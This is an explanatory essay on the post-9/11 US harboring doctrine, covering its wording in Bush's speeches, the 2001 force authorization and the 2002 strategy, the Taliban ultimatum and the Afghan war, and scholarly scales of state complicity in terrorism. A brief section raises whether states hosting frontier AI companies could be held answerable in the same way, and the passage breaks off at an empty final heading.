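# The post-9/11 harboring doctrine and whether it could apply to states that host frontier AI companies

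## What the United States declared after 11 September 2001

The harboring doctrine is a principle of US foreign policy under which the United States may treat those who shelter terrorists as it treats the terrorists themselves. President George W. Bush announced it on the evening of 11 September 2001. To harbor a group, in plain usage, is to give it a place to live, train and plan out of its enemies' reach. A host state is any state on whose territory the group operates, whether its government protects the group, tolerates it or is unaware of it. The term implies no blame. The president and Congress worded the doctrine in four different ways in about a year, and which of these governments it covers depends on the wording.

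On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Al-Qaeda was a private organization with no country of its own, but it had training camps in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country. *George W. Bush's Address to the Nation on September 11, 2001* (Milestone Documents in American History, 2008) recounts that President Bill Clinton responded to the bombing of two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998 by firing cruise missiles at four al-Qaeda training sites in Afghanistan. Bush's announcement three years later made the government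 that allowed the camps a potential target too.

President Bush spoke from the White House for about five minutes at 8:30 p.m. on 11 September. In his *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* (2001), he said that the United States would draw "no distinction between the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them." The director of central intelligence had told him that afternoon that the early signs all pointed to al-Qaeda, according to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. But Bush named no organization or country, so he announced the general rule before the public had a culprit.

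### Who wrote the sentence

Participants' accounts differ on who thought of the harboring line, but they agree that Bush wanted it. At a Hoover Institution panel about two decades later, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser in 2001, and Karen Hughes, his counselor, recalled that they and the White House staff had settled on a calm speech with no declaration of war. Bush added the line anyway, which Rice called "a policy decision."

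The Nation's *Who's in Charge?* reviewed two books from the period that discuss where the idea came from. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that the word "harbor" was Bush's own idea, and that Bush did not consult Vice President Dick Cheney, Secretary of State Colin Powell or Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld. David Frum, a speechwriter, wrote that he had put the idea into every draft. Both could be right. Hughes threw out the speechwriters' text that day and wrote her own, so Bush may have restored an idea that was lost with Frum's draft. None of these witnesses is disinterested. Rice and Hughes were loyal aides, Woodward depended on officials who spoke to him on background, and Frum was claiming a share in a famous line. But if Woodward is right about the consultation, the heads of the departments that would have to carry out the policy had no hand in its wording, which may help to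 explain why it was so loose.

The looseness of this policy showed later that night, when Bush met with a small group of advisers. He told them the United States would punish both the attackers and those who had harbored them. Rumsfeld urged the group to think broadly about who might have harbored them, and he mentioned Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran. According to the 9/11 Commission, he also wondered aloud how much evidence the United States would need before it dealt with these countries.

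### From a sentence to a statute and a strategy

On 12 September 2001, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft resolution on the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) prints the draft beside the final law. The draft would have let the president use force against anyone he determined had "planned, authorized, harbored, committed, or aided" in the attacks, and also to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression" against the country. The research service read that last phrase as allowing military action against any nation or group in the world, with no time limit and at the president's sole discretion. Key legislators strongly opposed the phrase, and Congress left it out.

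Congress also corrected the wording of the White House draft, under which a state could have "harbored" the attacks themselves. The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) refers instead to harboring the organizations or persons behind them. The Senate passed the resolution by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1, both on 14 September, and Bush signed it on 18 September. A new clause in the preamble gave him back a little of what he had lost in the changes to the draft. It acknowledges that the president has constitutional authority "to deter and prevent acts of international terrorism," and Bush pointed to it when he signed. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear how a court would treat that clause, since a preamble is not part of the operative law.

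Two days later Bush addressed a joint session of Congress, and this time officials properly reviewed the sentence on harboring. According to *The 2,988 Words That Changed a Presidency* (Max, 2001), which reconstructs the drafting from interviews with the staff, the draft threatened any nation that "harbors or supports terrorism." An official of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, asked what that meant for Syria, which was on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. The writers changed the verb to "continues to harbor," which one official told Max gave Syria "another chance to straighten up and fly right." The edit followed an argument among Bush's advisers at Camp David over whether to go after every state in the Middle East that had ever harbored terrorism. Powell, who wanted a narrow campaign against the terrorists, prevailed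 for the time being over Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, who wanted a broader statement that took in Iraq.

The last founding text is the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), which the administration sent to Congress a year after the attacks. It repeats the sentence of 11 September but adds the word "knowingly."

| Text | Whom it covers | The host's knowledge | Past or continued harboring | Consequence for the host |
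|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 11 September 2001 | "those who harbor" the attackers | No mention | Present tense | "no distinction"; no measure named |
| U.S. Congress, 18 September 2001 | Nations, organizations or persons that harbored the attackers | No mention; the president "determines" who qualifies | Past tense: "harbored" | "all necessary and appropriate force" |
| Bush, 20 September 2001 | The Taliban, and any nation that harbors or supports terrorism | No mention | "continues to harbor," counted "from this day forward" | The Taliban will "share in their fate"; other nations become a "hostile regime" |
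| White House, September 2002 | Those who harbor or aid terrorists | "knowingly" | Present tense | "no distinction" for knowing hosts; pressure on states to meet their responsibilities; help for governments that lack the capacity |

### What the host must know

In ordinary English, "harbor" implies some awareness, and early readers understood the sentence of 11 September that way. The Pentagon's news service, in *Bush: No Distinction Between Attackers and Those Who Harbor Them* (2001), described it as a warning to countries that "turn a blind eye" to terrorists within their borders. If mere presence counted as harboring, the sentence would cover far too many governments. In the *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001) on 20 September, Bush said that terrorists from al-Qaeda and its associates were in more than 60 countries. A year later the White House wrote of cells across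 much of the world, including North America and Europe. By that standard the United States would also have been harboring al-Qaeda, which nobody in the administration meant.

On that reading, "knowingly" only spelled out what most people had understood. But it left unclear whether willful ignorance counts as knowledge, as when a government takes care not to find out whom it is harboring. The administration also used the word inconsistently. In the letter that opens the same strategy, Bush promised to hold to account nations "compromised by terror, including those who harbor terrorists," without mentioning what they knew.

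The statute does not require that a nation knew it was harboring the attackers. It authorizes force against whichever nations the president "determines" to have harbored them, and it sets no standard of proof for that determination, so it does not answer Rumsfeld's question about evidence. The House voted down a proposal that would have required the president to report on his actions every 60 days. Knowledge was less of an issue for the Taliban than for other hosts, because the president had publicly addressed his demands to them and they could hardly claim not to know what Washington wanted.

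### Past hosts and present hosts

The statute and Bush's address of 20 September treat past harboring differently. Congress wrote "harbored" without giving a starting date, so the statute's wording would still cover a government that had sheltered al-Qaeda years earlier and then expelled it, such as that of Sudan, where bin Laden lived until 1996. Under the terms of Bush's speech, a nation that had sheltered terrorists up to 20 September 2001 and then stopped would not become a hostile regime.

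Congress set the limits of what the president could do, and he told foreign governments how he meant to use that power, so the statute and his statements do not contradict each other outright. The statute also requires that force serve "to prevent any future acts of international terrorism" by the same nations, organizations or persons. A host that had truly broken with al-Qaeda would fit that clause poorly, whatever it had done before. The president's softer line also makes practical sense, because a government that expects punishment for what it has already done gains nothing by changing course.

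Bush narrowed the doctrine in time but widened the range of groups it covered. On 11 September he had spoken of those who harbored the people behind "these acts," and Congress kept that link to the attacks in its statute. On 20 September he spoke of harboring or supporting "terrorism," without reference to any particular attack, and said that the war would go on until the United States had defeated "every terrorist group of global reach." The speech therefore covered states that sheltered groups with no part in the attacks, which the statute did not.

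### What the host could expect

On 11 September, Bush said the United States would make "no distinction" between the terrorists and those who harbor them, but he did not say what the penalty for harboring would be. In the sentence before, he had spoken of using intelligence and law enforcement to bring the guilty to justice, so a listener could have taken his statement as a promise to prosecute accomplices.

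Congress authorized force against any nation that harbored the attackers on the same terms as against the attackers themselves. Because the statute lists "aided" and "harbored" separately, it makes a government that gave al-Qaeda refuge a lawful target even if that government had no part in the plot. The Congressional Research Service once summarized the law as covering only parties "directly involved in aiding or materially supporting" the attacks, which is narrower than the statute's wording. As domestic law, the statute could settle only what the president might do under the US constitution. To justify force to other states, the United States claimed self-defense.

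On 20 September, Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps or "share in their fate." They did not comply, and the United States led an invasion of Afghanistan in October. Bush justified equating the Taliban with the terrorists in the language of criminal complicity: "By aiding and abetting murder, the Taliban regime is committing murder." Domestic courts apply a similar idea when they find that a person who helps a killer can be guilty of the killing. Bush's warning to other host states was vaguer. The United States would regard them as "hostile" regimes, but he did not say what would follow. The means he listed for the wider campaign ranged from diplomacy and financial pressure to "every necessary weapon of war."

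By 2002 the administration had a graded policy, at least on paper. It would treat hosts that knowingly sheltered terrorists the same as the terrorists. The White House also spoke of denying terrorists sanctuary by "convincing or compelling states to accept their sovereign responsibilities," which implies that a host could still avoid the harshest treatment by acting against them. The United States promised to help governments that lacked the capacity to fight terrorists themselves. The sentence of 11 September contains no such promise and does not distinguish a weak government from a complicit one.

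### The other "Bush doctrines"

Writers use the phrase "Bush doctrine" for several different things. Milestone Documents in American History uses it for the harboring principle. Bush himself used the word "doctrine" more loosely. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in November 2002 he told veterans he had announced a doctrine after the attacks that "either you're with the United States" and those who love freedom or "you're with the enemy." That doctrine demanded allegiance from every state, including those with no terrorists on their soil.

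Most often, though, the phrase refers to preventive war, and this is the most harmful confusion. Pre-emption in the strict sense means striking an enemy who is about to attack, while preventive war means striking one who might become dangerous later. The White House used the language of pre-emption in 2002, but its promise to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed" described prevention. PBS NewsHour's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) immediately connected the strategy with the campaign for military action against Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq.

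The harboring doctrine concerns who must answer for a terrorist group, while preventive war concerns how early a state may strike. One can accept either idea and reject the other, as Congress did in the week of the attacks when it authorized force against those who had harbored al-Qaeda but removed the words "deter and pre-empt." The two ideas were conflated in the case of Iraq, which Rumsfeld had named as a possible harborer on the first night and which the United States invaded in 2003. Objections to that war do not necessarily apply to the harboring doctrine declared on 11 September.

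### From terrorist groups to AI companies

The principle now comes up in discussions of frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. There are only a few such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they are private businesses. Some experts think their systems could endanger people in every country, either because someone misuses them or because humans lose control of them. People abroad have no say in what these companies do, and their own governments cannot ordinarily inspect the companies or shut them down. A company's host state, the country where it is located, does have that power. Anyone abroad who believes the danger is real therefore has a reason to ask whether a state should have to answer for a private threat to other countries that it could stop but allows to continue.

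## Afghanistan: the demand, the refusal and the war

When Bush told the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate, American diplomats had been warning them in similar terms for three years. According to the 9/11 Commission, after the embassy bombings and missile strikes of August 1998 the United States formally told the Taliban and the government of Sudan that it would hold them directly responsible for any attack on Americans by bin Laden's network as long as they sheltered it. The harboring doctrine began as a private warning about one network, and Bush announced it publicly in 2001 before acting on it.

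The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, collected many of the cables from those years in *The Taliban File Part IV* (2004). On 1 October 1998 the State Department told Mullah Omar, the Taliban's supreme leader, that those who "harbor and welcome terrorists must accept responsibility" for what the terrorists do. A cable of 19 October from the US embassy in Pakistan repeated that the United States "reserves the right to take military action" and "will hold the Taliban directly responsible" for any terrorism by bin Laden. The diplomats already worried that the threat would fade, so they wanted more pressure on the Taliban while the August missile strikes, which they called "a wasting asset", were still recent.

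### Warnings and sanctions before 2001

The United States pressed the Taliban to expel bin Laden more than 30 times between 1996 and the summer of 2001, according to a State Department tally in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004). Only three of these approaches came after Bush took office. The first approaches were barely threatening. In 1996 American officials said only that sheltering bin Laden would hurt Afghanistan's chances of rejoining the world community.

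The tone was very different on the evening of 3 February 1999, when Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, and Michael Sheehan, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, met Mullah Abdul Jalil, a close associate of Omar, in Islamabad. As Inderfurth described it in the Los Angeles Times' *Face to Face With the Taliban*, he told Jalil that bin Laden was still plotting against the United States and that Washington would hold the Taliban responsible for his actions. Jalil answered that bin Laden had become a burden, but that Afghan hospitality did not allow the Taliban to force out a guest. He also said bin Laden was under Taliban control and so could not be running a worldwide terrorist network. This defense was risky because claiming control over bin Laden gave the Taliban less excuse for what he did.

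Inderfurth thought his message went further than any before it, and he told CNN (2001) that it applied "henceforth." But the October 1998 cable had already said much the same, so probably only the rank of the messengers was new. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* recounts that Sheehan repeated the warning in December 1999, after arrests in Jordan pointed to a series of al-Qaeda attacks around the millennium. Inderfurth and Sheehan met other Taliban representatives in early 2000 and again made no progress. American envoys delivered the warning once more in 2001, but Bush told the Commission that he had not known of the Clinton administration's warnings when he weighed what to do about al-Qaeda early that year.

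The Taliban faced economic pressure as well as threats. In July 1999 Clinton issued an executive order that in effect declared the Taliban regime a state sponsor of terrorism. The Treasury blocked more than $34 million of Taliban assets in American banks, and the order froze $215 million in gold that the Afghan central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The UN Security Council added economic and travel sanctions that October. In December 2000 it passed Resolution 1333, which again demanded bin Laden's expulsion and banned arms shipments and military assistance to the Taliban. This second round of sanctions targeted the Taliban's top priority, their war against the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan factions that still held part of the country.

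The first UN sanctions briefly seemed to be working. In November 1999 American officials discussed whether the Taliban were looking for a way to get rid of bin Laden without losing face. But at the end of the year, the Taliban's Council of Ministers voted unanimously to stand by him. The 9/11 Commission found that outside pressure had no visible effect on Omar, who cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. Pakistan, the Taliban's main patron, kept sending arms despite the embargo.

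### The ultimatum

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush told his National Security Council that he wanted to strike the Taliban, wait to see whether they "got the message," and hit them much harder if they had not, according to the 9/11 Commission's summary. He wanted the military to choose targets that would influence the Taliban's behavior. Strategists call this compellence, which means using threats or limited force to make someone act, whereas deterrence tries to keep them from starting. Compellence depends on leaving the target something to lose, so that a regime that survives the first blow can still save itself by giving in.

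The State Department delivered its own plan the next day. It proposed giving the Taliban 24 to 48 hours to produce bin Laden and his deputies and shut down al-Qaeda's camps, after which the United States would use all necessary means to destroy the terrorist infrastructure. The fuller list of demands included telling the United States what they knew about al-Qaeda, freeing imprisoned foreigners and complying with the UN resolutions. The department did not expect the Taliban to comply, so it also planned for a coalition to go into Afghanistan. The ultimatum could still help recruit allies, who would find it easier to join a war if the Taliban had first turned down a way to avoid it.

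Bush approved the ultimatum on 17 September, and General Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, took it to the Taliban. Pakistan had just accepted seven American demands for help. The cables in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011) show that Mahmud reduced the American list to three conditions: hand bin Laden over to the International Court of Justice or extradite him, do the same with 13 of his lieutenants, and close all the training camps. (The court hears disputes between states and does not try individuals, so the first option would not have worked as stated.) Mahmud reported that the answer "was not negative on all these points" and that the Taliban's leaders were in "deep introspection." That could mean anything from partial consent to polite delay, and the report came from an official whose country badly wanted to avoid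 a war next door.

On 20 September Bush repeated the ultimatum publicly. Four days later Mahmud told Wendy Chamberlin, the US ambassador to Pakistan, that he was going back to Afghanistan. He begged the United States to "not act in anger," said that Omar was frightened, and argued that it would be better for the Afghans to deal with bin Laden themselves, because warlords would regain control of the country if the Taliban were gone. Chamberlin replied that Omar had so far refused to meet even one demand and that the trip could not delay military planning. On 28 September Mahmud met Jalil for two hours but made no progress. Omar agreed only to "think about" the proposals. Chamberlin confirmed that the United States would not negotiate.

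Washington sent its last message on 7 October, the day the bombing began. It asked Pakistan to tell the Taliban that the United States would hold their leaders personally responsible for any further attack, that handing over al-Qaeda's leaders was in the interest of the Taliban's own "survival," and that "every pillar of the Taliban regime will be destroyed." The message connected surrendering al-Qaeda's leaders with survival, but it did not promise that the bombing would stop if the Taliban complied.

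The Taliban had about three weeks to decide, far longer than the 48 hours in the State Department's draft. The United States also needed the time. General Tommy Franks, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Commission that the military had no ready plan for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and American diplomats still had to arrange bases in neighboring countries.

### From coercion to regime change

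US officials had considered removing the Taliban before the attacks. On 10 September 2001 the deputies of Bush's senior advisers agreed on a three-phase strategy. An envoy would give the Taliban a last chance. If they refused, the United States would covertly support their Afghan opponents, aiming for a stalemate in the civil war. If that also failed, it would try to topple the Taliban's leadership from within. Rice had told Bush that the strategy against al-Qaeda might take about three years.

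The attacks compressed this sequence into weeks. At Camp David on 15 and 16 September, General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented a plan whose possible large role for ground troops reportedly caught Bush's attention. In meetings on 21 September and 2 October, Bush approved a war plan with four phases: moving forces into the region, carrying out air strikes and special operations, conducting "decisive operations" to topple the regime and end al-Qaeda's sanctuary, and stabilizing the country. The 9/11 Commission describes no phase in which the United States would wait for the Taliban's answer. Within three weeks of proposing to coerce the regime, Bush had approved a plan to overthrow it.

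Rumsfeld also wanted the war to influence other governments. In a memorandum to Bush on 30 September, he proposed as a goal "new regimes in Afghanistan and another key State (or two) that supports terrorism," partly to strengthen efforts to change policies elsewhere. This goal is hard to reconcile with compellence, because if the fall of one host is meant to frighten the others, a last-minute surrender by that host would spoil the demonstration. By 16 October, a National Security Council strategy paper called for using "any and all Afghan tribes and factions" to eliminate both al-Qaeda and Taliban personnel, and it advised against any American military commitment once the Taliban had gone.

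The regime fell faster than American analysts expected. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated on 15 October that the Taliban had about 130 tanks around Kabul to the Northern Alliance's 40, and that the Alliance could not take and hold the city unless the balance changed. With help from American air power and small CIA and special forces teams, the Alliance took Mazar-e-Sharif on 9 November and Kabul four days later. Hamid Karzai took office as head of an interim administration on 22 December. The campaign killed or captured about a quarter of al-Qaeda's known leaders, but bin Laden, whom the United States had demanded for three years, escaped.

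### Why Omar refused

One explanation is that American threats were no longer credible. The strikes of August 1998 killed 20 to 30 people in the camps but, according to an internal review, probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. When al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000 and killed 17 sailors, neither Clinton nor Bush retaliated. The reasons were that the CIA had only a "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda was responsible and that Bush feared a feeble air strike would give bin Laden a propaganda victory. Still, the United States had promised to hold the Taliban responsible for the next attack but did not do so. On 4 September 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, warned that many in al-Qaeda and the Taliban might have drawn "the wrong lesson" and concluded that they could kill Americans without consequences.

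The weak credibility of American threats explains much of the Taliban's behavior before September 2001, though even the 1998 strikes had some effect at first. Two days after the strikes, Omar told a State Department official by telephone that he was open to a dialogue about bin Laden. A month later he refused to keep an earlier promise to the Saudis to expel bin Laden. But weak credibility does not explain the refusal in late September 2001. By then Congress had authorized war, Pakistan had sided with Washington and, if Mahmud was telling the truth, Omar was afraid. Omar may have expected another round of cruise missiles rather than the end of his government, but that is a guess.

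The Taliban said they would not hand over bin Laden because they lacked evidence against him. Omar asked for evidence in the telephone call of August 1998, and Washington sent a summary of its case the next day. The Taliban found it "too general." Their Supreme Court set a deadline of 20 November 1998 for proof and then ruled that there was not enough. Some of their conduct suggests that they were at least partly sincere in asking for evidence, or that they needed a legal reason they could show their followers. In October 1999 they proposed a trial before a panel of Islamic scholars, or monitoring of bin Laden by the UN or the Organization of the Islamic Conference. Milton Bearden, a former CIA officer who ran covert operations in Afghanistan in the 1980s, thought the Americans had missed the point of such offers. Dawn reported that he believed the Taliban were saying, "Do something to help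 us give him up."

Still, the evidence was probably not the main obstacle. After the court's ruling, a senior Taliban official, Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, told American diplomats that the Taliban's leaders did not consider the matter closed, which suggests that they cared about more than bin Laden's guilt. He also said that a videotape from the Americans had never gone before the court because it contained nothing new. Washington wanted bin Laden sent to a country that would put him on trial, and none of the offers went that far. In February 2001 the Taliban hinted that they might trade him for American recognition of their government, so by then the discussion had moved from the evidence to what the Taliban would get in return.

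Omar's attachment to bin Laden fits the whole period better. The 9/11 Commission called the foundation of their relationship "deep and personal" and found that Omar had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy. In September 1998 a Taliban envoy told the Americans that 80 percent of Taliban officials were against bin Laden's presence and that Omar was the main reason he stayed. The Long War Journal's *Mullah Omar and al Qaeda* (2009) discusses a cable from that December in which the US embassy in Pakistan reported that Omar was moving toward pan-Islamism, perhaps under bin Laden's influence. The Taliban also needed bin Laden's fighters for the war against the Northern Alliance. They spoke of hospitality too, and warned that their own people would overthrow them if they gave up a guest. *Taliban Met With U.S. Often* reports that Michael Malinowski, the official who had spoken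 to Omar on the telephone, told the Taliban that a guest may not go up to your roof and shoot at the neighbors.

Porter (2010), in *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror*, disputes this picture of the friendship. He notes that in February 1999, after an exchange of gunfire, the Taliban replaced bin Laden's bodyguards with their own men and took away his satellite telephone. That July, two Arab militants wrote to bin Laden about a "crisis" with Omar and talk of closing the camps. Porter's evidence shows that Omar tried to restrain bin Laden, but not that he was ever ready to give him up, and the camps stayed open.

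The remaining explanation is that the Taliban doubted whether compliance would save them. A target has no reason to yield to a threat if the punishment will come anyway. In September 2000 the US ambassador to Pakistan had assured a Taliban official that Washington "was not out to destroy the Taliban" and that relations could improve once they had dealt with bin Laden. A year later Chamberlin told Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that the time for dialogue had ended on 11 September. Musharraf asked whether the Americans meant to strike only bin Laden and his supporters or the Taliban as well. With hindsight, such doubts would have been reasonable, given what Rumsfeld was writing by the end of the month. But this explanation is inferred from American documents, not from Omar's own words, and it cannot explain why he refused in the years when Washington was offering that assurance. Most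 likely his loyalty to bin Laden decided the matter early, when refusing had few consequences for him, and by late September 2001 the Americans were giving him few reasons to reconsider.

### What the Taliban knew of the plot

The available evidence suggests that Omar knew al-Qaeda wanted to carry out a major attack on the United States in 2001, and that he opposed it at first. The 9/11 Commission's account does not indicate that he knew the targets, the method or the date. Bin Laden shared those details with only a small circle, although rumors of a coming attack spread through the camps that summer. The Taliban's leaders hoped to defeat the Northern Alliance that year, and an attack might bring the Americans into the war just as victory seemed near. Yet Omar reportedly objected on ideological grounds, not from fear of retaliation, and is said to have preferred attacks on Jews. If so, three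 years of American warnings, which were meant mainly for him, had little effect on him.

In late August bin Laden told al-Qaeda's council that the attack would go ahead. When some members objected, he replied that Omar had no authority to stop al-Qaeda from waging jihad outside Afghanistan. On 9 September al-Qaeda assassins killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Northern Alliance's commander, and the Taliban's delayed offensive began the next day. One of bin Laden's deputies had hoped that Massoud's death would appease the Taliban after the attacks on America. The Commission found "some scant indications" that Omar had come to accept the attacks by the time they took place.

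Much of this rests on the interrogation of captured al-Qaeda members, above all Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. The CIA titled one assessment of his statements "Precious Truths, Surrounded by a Bodyguard of Lies." Other testimony conflicts. An Egyptian militant who worked with both bin Laden and the Taliban, and sympathized with the Taliban, wrote that Omar had forbidden plans against American targets from the beginning, as Porter reports. But a 1998 intelligence report quoted bin Laden as saying that Omar had given him a free hand to act in any country, a claim he had an interest in making.

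The United States warned the Taliban that it would hold them responsible for whatever bin Laden did while he was their guest. The warnings did not depend on the Taliban knowing of a particular plot, and bin Laden's intentions were well known. In December 1998 the Taliban let him give interviews, supposedly to renounce terrorism, but he used them to call on Muslims to kill Americans. A Taliban envoy complained that bin Laden had tricked them, but the Taliban still let him stay.

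## Sponsoring, tolerating and failing to stop: degrees of state complicity

The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda but apparently did not direct its attacks. Some governments have been far more involved with terrorist groups, while many others have simply left them alone. Researchers place such conduct on a scale, from directing a group at the top, through active and then passive sponsorship, to inability to act at the bottom. The political scientist Daniel Byman, a former 9/11 Commission staff member, has written at length about the lower half of the scale, where most governments with terrorists on their soil belong.

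### Four steps

A state directs a group when it controls what the group does and uses it to carry out state policy. *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism* (Byman 2008) gives the example of al-Sa'iqa, a Palestinian organization that Syria created and used to try to undermine the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Such control is rare because most groups have their own aims.

An active sponsor deliberately gives a group money, arms, training or other important help but does not control it. Libya did this for the Provisional IRA, the main armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. *A New Typology for State-Sponsored International Terrorism* (Reeves, 2011) reports that in the mid-1980s Libya shipped the group five to ten tons of plastic explosive and about 120 tons of other arms, including anti-aircraft missiles. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, shared no ideology with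 the group but wanted to hurt Britain.

A passive sponsor knowingly lets a group raise money, recruit or live on its territory without aiding it directly. Canada long allowed supporters of the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, to collect money door to door and at rallies. Reeves estimates that these collections raised up to $1 million a month. Canada had nothing to gain from the war, but it did not see the Tigers as a threat to itself.

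A government is least complicit when it cannot stop a group because it does not control its own territory or is weaker than the group. In the 1970s Lebanon was split among rival militias, and its government could not prevent Palestinian groups from attacking Israel from Lebanese soil. Israel still invaded Lebanon in 1982.

A safe haven can count as either active or passive sponsorship. Byman lists it as a form of active support but also says passive sponsors let a group enjoy sanctuary. The difference is presumably whether the government offers the refuge or only tolerates it. The Taliban offered bin Laden refuge, but the money went from al-Qaeda to the Taliban. The 9/11 Commission's staff estimated the payments at $10 million to $20 million a year, perhaps two-thirds of the Taliban's budget.

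### Rival scales

Other writers divide the scale differently. Reeves, a US Air Force major, proposed five steps in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

| Step | What the state does | Byman's categories in 2008 | Reeves's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Controls the group | Control | Direct control |
| Active sponsorship | Deliberately aids the group | Coordination; contact | Sponsorship; support |
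| Passive sponsorship | Knowingly leaves the group alone | Knowing toleration; unconcern | Toleration |
| Inability | Cannot stop the group | Incapacity | Incapacity |

Where each writer places a given case matters more than the labels they use. Reeves classifies Iran's relationship with Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, as direct control, because Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped found the movement in 1982 and its leaders pledged loyalty to Ayatollah Khomeini. Byman places the relationship one step lower, under coordination, and wrote in 2008 that Hezbollah had become "more partner than proxy." Much of Reeves's evidence of Iranian control comes from the 1980s, so the two may be describing different decades.

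Reeves also reviews several older schemes. In 1989, Richard Erickson, an Air Force officer, drew up a four-step scale and Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, drew up a six-step one, mainly to work out when international law permits force. Boaz Ganor, an Israeli specialist, ranked the kinds of help a state gives, from ideological support to attacks by its own agents. Paul Pillar sorted countries by their relations with the United States. He called the governments on the State Department's list "sponsors", and friends and allies that fell short only "enablers". His scheme describes American policy well, but it cannot be used to judge whether an ally has behaved as badly as an enemy. Pillar distrusted distinct categories and thought they had hampered policy.

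### Byman's account of passive sponsorship

Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, counts a government as a passive sponsor if it knows about a terrorist group's activities, could act against them or build the capacity to do so, and chooses not to. He excludes governments that try to stop a group and fail (such as Spain with its Basque separatists), governments unaware of serious activity (such as Indonesia before 2001), and failed states (such as Somalia).

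By 2008 he listed ignorance and incapacity as types of passive sponsorship, although he had ruled both out three years earlier. The earlier definition is better for assigning blame, because it is hard to call a government complicit in something it neither knew about nor could have stopped.

Byman draws three usual reasons for passivity from four cases. The reasons often occur together: the public sympathizes with the group's cause, the group does not seem to threaten the government, and inaction does the government little harm.

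Before 2001, Saudi Arabia's ruling family was al-Qaeda's enemy and reportedly tried to have bin Laden killed in Sudan. Yet Saudi citizens were al-Qaeda's main donors, and terrorists diverted money from Saudi charities that had official patronage. Two government ministers supervised al-Haramain, a foundation important to al-Qaeda's fundraising. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or its senior officials, funded al-Qaeda. The kingdom had no system for overseeing charities, and its officials often ignored American requests for information. But the Commission also found that the US government often gave the Saudis too little information to act on and did not make the matter a priority, which weakens the claim that Saudi officials knew about the funding.

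**Pakistan.** Before 2001 Pakistan was on two steps of the scale at once. It armed and trained groups fighting India in Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. It also let those groups work with al-Qaeda, which ran at least five camps for Kashmiri fighters. Byman calls this active support for the Kashmiri groups and passive support for al-Qaeda. The two are hard to separate, since Pakistan benefited from the training al-Qaeda provided. The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that bin Laden could have returned to Afghanistan in 1996 if Pakistan had disapproved.

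**Greece.** November 17, a small Marxist group, shot dead the CIA's station chief in Athens in 1975. It later committed more than 100 attacks and at least 23 murders, and the police did not catch any member until a bomb went off by mistake in 2002. Greece had been under a military dictatorship until 1974, and many Greeks feared a strong police force more than a few dozen terrorists. Governments deliberately kept the security services weak and divided. Parliament passed tough anti-terrorism laws in 1978 and 1990, and the socialist party Pasok repealed each when it next came to power. The word "sponsor" fits Greece least well, because Greek politicians and businessmen were among the victims.

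In the plain sense of the word, the United States once harbored IRA terrorists. The Irish Northern Aid Committee (Noraid) raised between $3 million and $5 million for the IRA from Americans, and found jobs and new identities for fugitives. A network run by George Harrison bought about 2,500 guns. Perhaps 80 percent of the IRA's weapons came from the United States until Libya became the main supplier. The FBI ignored the arms traffic for part of the 1970s, and an American judge refused to extradite an IRA member who had killed a British soldier, ruling that the crime was political. After British pressure, the United States began to break up the arms networks in the early 1980s, and in 1986 it agreed to a treaty that no longer treated violent acts as political offenses.

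### Inaction and the attacks of 2001

Byman argues that inaction by governments that did not sponsor al-Qaeda contributed at least as much to the 11 September attacks as the group's haven in Afghanistan did. Al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with little interference, collected donations in Saudi Arabia, planned operations in Malaysia and sent operatives to the United States. In a shorter article from the same year, Brookings' *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), he wrote only that this inaction "proved vital."

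The weaker version is easier to defend. The plot needed money, recruits and a place to organize, and since all three were necessary, there is no obvious way to rank them. Byman's own evidence also shows how much the haven mattered. He cites an American estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 foreign volunteers trained in Afghanistan after 1996, and he wrote in 2008 that al-Qaeda, by then regrouping in Pakistan, had nothing comparable. A large contribution to the plot also doesn't prove guilt, since Byman's list includes the United States, which did not knowingly tolerate the hijackers. Still, his argument shows that a policy aimed only at open sponsors would have missed much of what al-Qaeda depended on.

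### How "no distinction" flattens the scale

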